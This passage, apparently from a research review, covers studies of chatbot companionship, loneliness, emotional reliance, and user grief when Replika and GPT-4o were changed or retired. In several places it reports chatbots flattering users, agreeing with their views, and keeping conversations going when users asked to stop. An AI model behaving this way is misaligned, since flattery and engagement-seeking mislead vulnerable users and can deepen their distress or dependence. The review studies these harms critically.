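An average fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, which would hardly matter to any individual. It could also mean that one person in ten fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, a large drop that would matter a great deal to them, and nobody else changed. Benefits can also cancel out harms. If a chatbot helps one shy man rehearse a difficult conversation and helps another avoid having one, the average may not change.

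Ibrahim and colleagues tested for such differences and found that weaker social ties, a more agreeable personality and greater trust in AI did not change the results on their main outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that sycophancy affects only isolated people. But social satisfaction was not among the main outcomes, and a trial needs far more participants to detect a difference between subgroups than an overall effect.

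Serious harm to a few people is even harder to detect. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of participants in every group moved from below to above the threshold for probable depression or anxiety by the follow-up, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hobby group had only about 250 people. If discussing personal problems had raised the share from 7% to 10%, which would mean 30,000 additional cases among a million people, the trial would probably have missed it.

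Ibrahim and colleagues make the related argument that small effects could add up when hundreds of millions of people use the same few products. That is true only if the effects last. In the American study, the chatbot gained on friends and family as a source of advice early on, and the gain then stayed about the same, which suggests a quick adjustment more than a gradual one. Participants' feeling of being understood by the chatbot was still growing when the three weeks ended, and nobody has run such an experiment long enough to find out where the growth stops.

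## Studies that follow existing users for months or years

Most experiments that assign people to use a chatbot last only weeks, but people may confide in one for years. To study longer use, researchers have followed people who chose to use chatbots. Some repeated the same survey over a year, others compared people's social media posts before and after they started using a chatbot, and a few collected diaries, interviews and chat histories. These studies reflect ordinary use better than experiments do, but people who choose to use chatbots differ from people who don't, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

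### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use could include asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots this way. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

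Repeated surveys can help show which came first, because they allow a test in each direction. In its basic form, the test is a pair of equations:

later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier isolation

Suppose two women feel equally lonely in January, but only one of them talks to a chatbot. If she is the lonelier of the two by May, and most such pairs show the same pattern, b is positive. Now suppose two men use chatbots equally in January, but one is lonelier. If he uses them more than the other man by May, and most such pairs show the same pattern, d is positive. Both can be positive at once, in which case loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

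| Pattern over four months | Single question on emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lonelier or less connected people later used chatbots more | Yes | Yes |
| People who used chatbots more later became lonelier or less connected | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, because both measures support it. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on one question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said she would expect chatbot use to affect a passing feeling of isolation more than a person's settled view of their social life. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and when researchers test several links, one may appear by chance. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution.

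They also asked about events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, which might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Breakups tended to reduce social connection but were not followed by more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the result. A slow change they didn't ask about, such as worsening depression, could still explain it. The average frequency of social use stayed about the same all year, which suggests that people don't generally slide into heavier use, though a few may have.

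Other evidence on loneliness is mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, but feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate each student's usual level from changes around it, but the calculation failed, so the results may partly reflect lasting differences between students. A randomised experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), asked some people to stop using AI. Loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the hours they usually spent with AI each day made no difference. Account age was not randomised, and early adopters may differ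 in other ways.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, 331 were still using the site. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and they also disclosed more to it and used it more for companionship. Among the 331, the share who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 52% (173 people) to 66% (217).

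The paper's title links sustained companionship to lower well-being, but this link is weak and its direction is uncertain. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. Instead, people who were using chatbots heavily at the end reported less time with other people in person, and people with less of that time reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of the whole path, in standard deviations:

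−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being by this route, which is too little to notice. Zhang and colleagues also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. A man who works from home may talk to a character because he sees few people, and his answers would look the same as if the character had replaced his friends.

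Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. At the start, those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively and had been less happy. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for anything they did not measure.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Posts that people wrote at the time avoid the problem of faulty memory. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led by Aalto University in Finland, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and took each user's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date. They then compared everything each person had posted in the year before that date with everything from the year after.

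They compared 1,984 Replika users with three other groups: people who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals. To match them, the researchers calculated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. They compared people only with others who had a similar probability. They then estimated how much more the Replika users had changed:

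difference = (after − before for Replika users) − (after − before for matched users)

For example, if the share of posts that sounded lonely rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among the others, the difference between the two increases would be 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting the second increase removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone on Reddit, such as a gloomy winter.

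Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide classified the language of the posts. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, or about four to six extra posts in every 1,000. The extra rise was 0.61 to 1.39 points for signs of suicidal thoughts and 1.28 to 1.83 points for depression. The paper also gives differences of 63% to 106% for loneliness, which sound much larger, probably because such posts are rare. Replika users also wrote more about their relationships with other people, which the researchers count as a possible benefit.

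The timing seriously weakens any claim that Replika caused the distress. In interviews, people said they had turned to companion apps during loneliness, bereavement or the end of a relationship. If a woman's husband dies in March and she joins a Replika forum in April, her posts will become sadder whatever the app does. Matching her with someone who wrote similarly the year before does not account for his death. The researchers also used the date of a post as the starting date, but she may have been using the app for months by then.

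A user's first post in a Replika forum marks the start of the later period, so only the later posts can include posts from those forums. Someone who writes "My Replika helps when I'm lonely" is mentioning loneliness, but may not have become lonelier. Some people may also have come to the forum because they were upset about a change to the app, such as Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in early 2023, near the start of the study period.

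A group's language can therefore show that its members have begun to write more about distress, but not that they have become ill. Someone who used to hide suicidal thoughts and now describes them might even be closer to getting help. Aalto's announcement, which HIIT published as *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, calls the research one of the first "causal" long-term studies of its kind, but the paper states that it cannot establish true causality.

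The interviews, with 18 users of companion apps, suggest how a chatbot could both comfort and isolate someone. Some participants used a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations. One man, who never knew what to say to a friend, practised with a fictional character who resembled her. Another participant said she no longer saw the need for friends because "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human contact first but usually ended up in bed chatting with the app. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an effortless companion makes human company seem more demanding. The researchers who ran the American experiment with a sycophantic chatbot offered a similar explanation, but neither explanation has been tested.

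### How practical use becomes reliance

Vecchione and colleagues followed people over six months and found that few had planned to move from using a chatbot for practical tasks to relying on it emotionally. One woman noticed the change only when she asked herself, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" By then the chatbot was part of how she dealt with her feelings.

Some people used the chatbot more and more between other kinds of support. They went over what a therapist or partner had said to them, sometimes at length. The longest sessions recorded in the diaries lasted four hours. One woman said the chatbot encouraged her to analyze every conversation when she could have moved on much sooner. Another became more distressed as it kept asking her questions, and later resolved the matter by talking to a human therapist.

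Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that such accidental beginnings also change later choices, because someone who gets a warm reply from a chatbot once is more likely to go back to it than to call a friend. They cite the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. Among participants assigned to personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, while the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. This supports the claim that personal conversations shift preferences, but not that people stumble into them, since the researchers told these participants what to talk about. The trial also measured only whom people said they would prefer, not whom they called.

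Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed saw the risks and tried to limit them. They wrote standing instructions against the flattery, which they called "glazing", asked for both sides of a dispute, or checked one chatbot's answer with another. One man compared the effort of redirecting the chatbot to pulling on a leash. A woman who wished her chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more" also found it hard to end a conversation, because the chatbot replied even when she told it to stop. Others set themselves time limits.

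People who can explain sycophancy may still find it persuasive. One participant said that if she had been in a worse state, she could easily have been drawn in. The 18 participants were volunteers who were probably more reflective than most users, and keeping a diary may have made them notice habits they would otherwise have ignored. Their accounts show how people can come to rely on a chatbot despite their doubts, but can't be used to estimate how common this is.

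### Three years of panic attacks

The longest record, *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), follows one man, Pan, a researcher with panic disorder who used ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. He reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms from chats, health records, photographs and accounts by friends, relatives and professionals. ChatGPT played a part in 31 of them. He also examined 87 conversations (3,328 messages) about panic and related worries.

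A panic attack can feel like a heart attack, and a person who fears one may check their pulse repeatedly. ChatGPT's explanations made familiar sensations less frightening to Pan, but when a symptom was new or had changed, he again feared that he was seriously ill. He also found some advice hard to follow during an attack, and some replies led him to check his body again. His symptoms or his search for help could continue after a chat had ended calmly, which the transcript alone would not show.

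Over the three years, Pan became more selective about the advice he followed and less afraid of his prescribed medication. He also called friends and relatives less often during attacks, though he still relied on them and on professional care at other times. He may have learned to cope by himself, or ChatGPT may have replaced some of the support his friends and relatives used to give. His record is not enough to show which, because he was also receiving treatment and the model behind ChatGPT changed repeatedly.

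Pan and colleagues propose that a chatbot for people with panic should give advice they can use in their current state, help them stop repeated checking, and keep useful knowledge and human contacts available for the next attack. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. Pan alone coded his conversations with the chatbot, and his co-authors never inspected them. He also knew more about panic, health data and prompting than most people who turn to a chatbot during a panic attack. Still, few other studies cover so many episodes in one person, including those in which he did not use the chatbot.

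### What builds trust, and what breaks it

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied trust in 24 people who already used AI for emotional support at least weekly. For two weeks, participants wrote a diary entry after each such conversation, and many also shared the chat. The researchers then interviewed them. The account of how trust developed relies mainly on what participants remembered in those interviews, so it may make the process seem tidier than it was.

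Half of the 24 participants recalled either doubting that a chatbot could offer emotional support or feeling that they should learn to use AI because it was here to stay. Nine said they had drifted from other uses into personal ones. Eleven had checked what the chatbot told them, for instance against what a doctor had said, and trusted it more when the answers matched. Twenty-two said they tended to feel better during or after a conversation, which gave them a reason to return. Eleven said that use had become a habit or that they had grown close to the chatbot. One described picking up the phone and starting an "emotional dump" without thinking about it.

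Learning to steer the chatbot also built trust. Seventeen participants gave it feedback, background or instructions until its answers suited them. "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond," one said. Steering can make the advice more relevant, for example when someone explains that she can't ask her mother for help because her mother is ill. But it can also produce answers that are merely pleasant to read. Both kinds of steering make the answers feel like a better fit, so the extra trust is poor evidence that the advice has improved.

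Trust fell when a reply showed that the chatbot had not understood. A Character.ai character began flirting with one participant who was sharing a worry, and OpenAI flagged another participant's description of a traumatic childhood experience under its content policy. Users of companion apps told Yuan and colleagues that generic sympathy was good enough at first but disappointed them once they confided something painful. A chatbot advised one lonely man, who had nobody to contact, to reach out to more people. Changes to the product can also break trust, as with the participant who lost the partner he had built on GPT-4o.

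Yet people often kept using the chatbot after such failures. Most participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues said they did not fully trust the chatbot's answers and judged each one for themselves. This is sensible, but it also means that a bad answer may not lower their opinion of the chatbot, because they never expected every answer to be good. Many also held the user mainly responsible if something went wrong, though they were asked about users in general and might feel differently about harm to themselves. If they do apply the same view to themselves, they may blame their own prompt after following bad advice and try again.

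Several kinds of trust may be involved, and an error may damage only one of them. Someone can doubt a chatbot's facts but still count on it to answer at three in the morning without judging them. A factual error does not weaken that expectation, and every quick, kind reply confirms it. People may not notice the error in a sycophantic answer, because it agrees with what they already think. This would explain why the people in both interview studies could list a chatbot's faults in detail and still use it the next day.

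Volpato and colleagues excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, the people for whom misplaced trust may be most dangerous. They also recruited only frequent users, so the sample left out people who had lost trust and stopped. Studying how trust ends would require following new users and keeping in touch with those who quit.

### Missing care as well as design

Vecchione and colleagues argue that seductive software only partly explains why people rely on chatbots. In their view, what looks like overreliance may be a reasonable response to a lack of other help, because the people they interviewed were often choosing between a chatbot and nothing. One had asked the online therapy company BetterHelp for a lower price, but could not afford even that. Others had moved for work or study and lost their therapist and their friends at the same time. An immigrant struggled to find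 a suitable therapist in a new health system.

KFF's poll gives this argument some support, since uninsured adults were more likely than insured ones to have sought mental health information from AI. But some insured adults had done so too, and a shortage of therapists cannot be the only reason people confide in a chatbot. Some people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had friends or a therapist but felt ashamed to talk to them. All 24 people in the study by Volpato and colleagues valued convenience, and 17 felt safer from judgement or unwanted disclosure with a chatbot than with people.

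The argument that design deepens reliance is based on features people encountered every day, including a question at the end of each reply, praise by default, and no natural stopping point. Several participants believed that companies had chosen these features to keep them chatting. They may be right, but interviews with users can't show what a company intended, and a follow-up question can also be meant to help. Vecchione and colleagues disclose that they began with the view that existing AI governance was inadequate.

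The two explanations call for different remedies. If people lack information, a warning that the chatbot is not a therapist might help. These users already knew that, so a warning would change little unless they also had somewhere else to go. An experiment could separate the causes by offering some regular users affordable therapy and giving others a chatbot that ends conversations sooner. If reliance fell mainly in the therapy group, lack of access to care would be the more important cause. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment.

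### What long-term studies still need to measure

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts once with one who mentions them more and more often. A classifier might rate each message the same, and only the trend would show that the second user is getting worse. The paper calls for measures of how users change, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects.

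Questionnaires for loneliness, emotional attachment and compulsive use exist, but few researchers have given them repeatedly to the same chatbot users for a year or more. The two surveys that lasted a year focused on loneliness and well-being, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact at the end but not at the start, so they could not tell whether chatbots displaced it. They also had no record of changes to Character.AI during the year. Surveys four months apart are too infrequent to detect a bad week in which someone talks to a chatbot every night and then stops.

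Studies should also measure trust repeatedly and check whether it is deserved. Researchers could ask people every few months how much they rely on a chatbot's advice, and have clinicians rate samples of that advice, to see whether trust falls when the advice gets worse. Software might eventually estimate people's moods from their messages so that they need to fill in fewer questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be biased or fail to measure what they are supposed to. Full chat histories would be more informative than any survey, though people may confide less in the chatbot if they know researchers will read them.

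## What happens to users when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn

Product changes can help researchers separate a chatbot's effects from those of the troubles that lead people to use it. When a company alters a chatbot overnight, the timing is unrelated to any one user's divorce or illness. If thousands of users become upset that day, the change is a likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because events outside their control determine who goes through the change and when.

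Natural experiments usually lack an unaffected group for comparison, because companies change a chatbot for everyone at once. News reports and angry forum threads also appear at the same time and may upset users further.

### Why a new manner can seem like a new person

Whether people perceive an identity discontinuity depends on what they think makes someone the same individual over time. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychological experiments, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people judge whether someone is still the same person after a change. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people consider a change in moral character or personality more disruptive to identity than a change in memories or desires. People's judgements about relatives with neurodegenerative diseases follow the same pattern.

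Changes that affect a relationship seem to matter most to whether we feel someone is still the same person, perhaps because they alter how that person treats us. For example, a man whose mother has forgotten his wedding but is as gentle as ever may feel that she is still herself, though he might say she was gone if she remembered everything but had turned cruel.

If people judge chatbots in the same way, a new model can have a user's whole history and still seem like a stranger. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had created a "family" of characters on GPT-4o and expected that characters on GPT-5 "would have all of 4o's memories, but they wouldn't be the same beings". De Freitas and colleagues found that users thought a companion's identity changed more when it became cold or refused erotic roleplay than when it lost its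 facial expressions.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users reportedly did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last.

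De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to search for phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25% of posts) | 141 (38%) |
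| Positive posts per day | 24 (26%) | 60 (16%) |
| Posts with mental health phrases | 4 in total (0.13%) | 63 in total (0.65%) |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 in total (0.10%) | 321 in total (3.30%) |

Negative posts became six times as common, but much of that rise came from people posting more about everything, so the share of posts that were negative is a better measure. Averaged day by day, that share rose by 11 percentage points, slightly less than implied by the table, which gives busy days more weight. It fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022, so the season does not explain the rise. It also fell by four points after Replika introduced the "Ask Replika" feature in June 2023, so users do not complain about every update. Neither comparison can separate the effect of losing roleplay from the effects of the Italian order and the publicity around it.

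The number of positive posts also rose, but when the researchers looked at posts that the software had labelled joyful, they mostly found jokes, irony, tips for getting around the filter and fond memories of the old companion, rather than pleasure at the change.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, including 40 that linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika. The 3,784 people who posted were a tiny fraction of the app's roughly 2.5 million active users, and probably among the most committed. The paper's abstract refers to "deteriorated mental health", but forum posts are not diagnoses and cannot establish that. They do show that many users were distressed by the change and described it as a loss.

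Replika users missed more than the sexual content. Free users had never had access to erotic roleplay, yet some of them also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. De Freitas and colleagues compare the event to a divorce in which one partner suddenly and completely rejects the other. When a chatbot declines a request in its own voice, it can seem to be rejecting the user, even if the refusal comes from a filter the company has just installed.

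### How close users feel, and what they expect to mourn

The same researchers asked 101 Replika users how close they felt to eight people and products, how much they could count on each, and how satisfied they were with each relationship. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika. The participants came from Reddit forums for Replika users. Most had monthly subscriptions, and 37% regarded their Replika as a partner, so the result probably describes enthusiasts better than casual users.

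In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they valued had ceased to exist. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, brand or game character, but less than a pet (64 versus 75 on a 100-point scale). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, which suggests that they distinguished grief from ordinary annoyance. But people can misjudge how they will feel about a loss, and the survey did not follow anyone who had lost a companion.

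### Whether a way back helps

On 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had joined before February restore the earlier version of their companion. De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such an offer in an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each person imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half also read that the company would let them return to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn the original companion, on a 100-point scale.

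| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion became cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When the companion had become cold, the option to restore the old one reduced expected mourning by about 12 points. These participants still expected to mourn much more than people whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because people suspected that the company had altered something they could not see. Participants only imagined the update and read about the option, so the experiment cannot show how people feel once they have the old companion back.

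Improvements can also cause a sense of loss. In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change, a companion that understood language better, or one so capable that it could love more than 600 other users at the same time. Expected mourning averaged 14 points for no change, 21 for better language skills and 40 for the most capable companion. Even people who imagined only better language skills were much more likely than those who imagined no change to feel that the original companion had gone. A company that judges an update by its technical quality could therefore be surprised by users' reactions.

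### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI said that paying users could keep the old model (Fortune, 2026).

Users did not get GPT-4o back entirely. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who paid to keep GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore get replies from a different model when they became upset.

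OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. According to the company, newer models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

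The 0.1% figure shows that few people chose GPT-4o, but it understates demand among those who had access to it. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure could also represent many people, because 0.1% of even 100 million daily users is 100,000. It does not measure how much they relied on the model.

### What the protesters said they had lost

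In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could have influenced these percentages.

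Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights and fairness (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that being forced to switch caused a grievance separate from losing the companion. However, the link is partly true by definition, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.

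Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but did not test this explanation. The sample was small, and Naito coded it with the help of a language model. The two studies' figures for English posts, 27% and 38%, also show how much the result depends on which posts a researcher collects and what counts as attachment.

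*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study, also covers the retirement. It analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history. This seems to fit the idea that personality matters more than memory. However, ChatGPT could still draw on old chats after the switch, so people had less reason to complain about losing them. A language model assigned the categories, and the published checks of its accuracy are still preliminary.

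Users sometimes grieved for the old model while switching to the next one. Sixth Tone describes a woman who held a funeral for her GPT-4o "husband" on the evening of 13 February, after reluctantly subscribing to GPT-5.2 and giving it a new name. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a transition went smoothly.

None of these studies measured anyone's mental health before and after the switch. They show what a vocal group felt strongly enough to post, but not how many ChatGPT users grieved, for how long, or whether anyone became ill.

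### Did the later models lose empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by writing 14 conversations of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Three OpenAI models went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies, and a language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several scales.

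| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly overall, though the newer models scored slightly higher in the mental health conversations. They were also better at detecting danger. In one conversation involving a 17-year-old in acute distress with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

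On the other hand, the newer models were more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give. The advice safety score dropped most in a conversation about panic attacks, from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. It isn't clear that every such reply was worse for the user. The clinicians behind DistressBench marked models down for offering too few practical steps, so two sets of experts could disagree about the same advice.

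Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users misidentified what had changed. Their scoring tool belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of independent clinicians. They also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, although most ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2. They ran the tests through a developer interface, without the memories and custom instructions that had shaped people's companions.

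The test may also have hidden a real difference between the models. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could have made a less warm model sound more like GPT-4o. Average scores were close to nine out of ten, leaving little room for one model to stand out. Users who say that a model has lost its empathy may mean that it no longer teases them or talks as they do, and a model can change in these ways while remaining just as kind.

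The study is still evidence against the claim that newer models are generally unable to respond with empathy. It also suggests that a model can get better at recognising a crisis without sounding less caring. To test the protesters' claim more directly, researchers could ask regular users to compare unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and the models that actually replaced it, with each user's memories and instructions in place.

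### Continuity or withdrawal

Companies have some responsibility for the attachments they encourage. Replika advertised "The AI companion who cares" and let subscribers choose a partner or spouse as their relationship status, then changed these companions without warning. Lai argues that a company that deliberately creates such a persona cannot treat its withdrawal as a purely technical matter. Users can't switch to another provider and keep the same companion, because the company controls the model. The change may also remove the main source of support for someone who cannot afford therapy.

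This argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a companion. But after August 2025 the company knew that some people were attached to GPT-4o, so it could foresee that retiring the model would hurt them.

One argument for withdrawal is that people can become attached to a chatbot that harms them. OpenAI had already reversed one GPT-4o update because it was so sycophantic, and the model later became the subject of lawsuits. In Keeman and Keeman's test, it sometimes missed signs that a teenager was in danger. If attached users could veto changes, the most habit-forming chatbots would be the hardest to fix. Naito similarly warns that attachment can make later safety changes politically and commercially difficult. The 150 posts show only that people were angry, but within days OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o.

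OpenAI's statements leave it unclear how far safety influenced its decision to retire GPT-4o. According to Wu, the company had said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Yet it did not call GPT-4o unsafe in its January announcement. If OpenAI believed the model was dangerous, offering it to subscribers for another six months is hard to justify. Otherwise, the retirement was less urgent, and users had a stronger claim to a longer transition.

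The two duties conflict less than they seem to. Users can be entitled to a careful ending even if they are not entitled to the same model forever. A serious danger can justify immediate withdrawal, but the company can sometimes limit the withdrawal to the people at risk. The Italian authority was concerned about minors, for instance, so Replika might have restricted the feature for anyone whose age it could not verify and given verified adults some notice. This would have required working age checks.

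### Notice and gradual transition

With advance notice, people can save what they want to keep, arrange other support and say goodbye. One user in Lai's study, who had named the chatbot Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." OpenAI gave no real notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in February 2026.

Users still protested after two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. But the February retirement was final and the movement was already organised, so the higher peak does not show that giving notice failed. Waiting can itself be painful. In the month-long British trial, for example, participants' sadness about conversations ending rose mostly in the last week. Nobody has tested whether two days', two weeks' or three months' notice is best.

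How a company announces a change may matter too, and improving it takes little effort. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*, users said GPT-4o's later retirement felt carelessly handled, and some were hurt that it fell on the day before Valentine's Day.

Naito recommends a period of overlap, which would let people try the new model while they still have the old one. Paying ChatGPT users had about six months of this with GPT-4o, though OpenAI had not planned it. After its May 2026 change, the company allowed three months, again only for subscribers. This left out free users, who may be less able to afford other help.

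Instead of providing an overlap, a developer can change one model gradually under the same name. Small changes may be less shocking, but users can't tell what has changed or choose when to switch. They may also start to suspect changes that never happened, as some participants in the experiment on restoring companions seem to have done.

Companies could learn more about how an update affects users by giving it to a random half of willing users a month before the rest and comparing loneliness, distress and use of other support in the two groups. This would provide the comparison group that natural experiments usually lack, and users would lose only a version that the company already planned to change.

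### Restoration and export of memory

Restoring an old version of a chatbot can help people who lost it without warning, but it can also prolong the loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions that had changed or disappeared. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user loaded old conversations into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being unable to stop. People who considered the loss final tended to look back on it and move on, and those who had ended the relationship themselves showed the most closure.

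These patterns suggest a risk in restoring a model without saying for how long. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August and withdrew it in February, which some users described to TechRadar as a broken promise. A company could give an end date when it restores a model, so that users know whether it is staying or is only back to give them time to adjust. The patterns do not prove that certainty helps people recover, because those who choose to leave may already be ready to, and people who have moved on may stop posting.

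Exporting memories is of limited help, because a file of past conversations does not contain the model that wrote the replies. The man with the ChatGPT partner, whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, called his copy of her on another platform "a xerox of a Xerox". Some people in the Reddit communities were more satisfied after moving character descriptions, chat logs and instructions to another service. One reported partly "reincarnating" a companion on Gemini.

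By contrast, Lai found that few #keep4o protesters described moving their companion elsewhere, and most treated it as inseparable from the model. The groups probably differ because people who had moved successfully had less reason to campaign for GPT-4o's return.

Exported records can be useful even without recreating the old chatbot. A person could take a list of what calms them during a panic attack, or notes from months of thinking about a divorce, to another chatbot or a therapist. These files can contain very private information, so users would need to be careful about where they upload them.

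Releasing the model itself would preserve its manner much better. In Wu's study, 3.5% of posts that made a specific demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which included publishing the model so that people could run it themselves. But the company could not correct or withdraw a published model, which would be a serious drawback if the model missed signs of suicide risk.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designing an ending into companions from the start. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which people already expect to disappear. It tells the user that their connection has "a beginning, a middle, and an end", reviews what they have practised, and encourages them to use it with other people. Nobody has tested these designs with users. One mock-up suggests ending the relationship after the user has reached out to a friend, and a lonely person might experience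 that as losing the companion for making progress. Letting the user choose when to end the relationship would reduce that risk.

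## Case reports, health records and lawsuits

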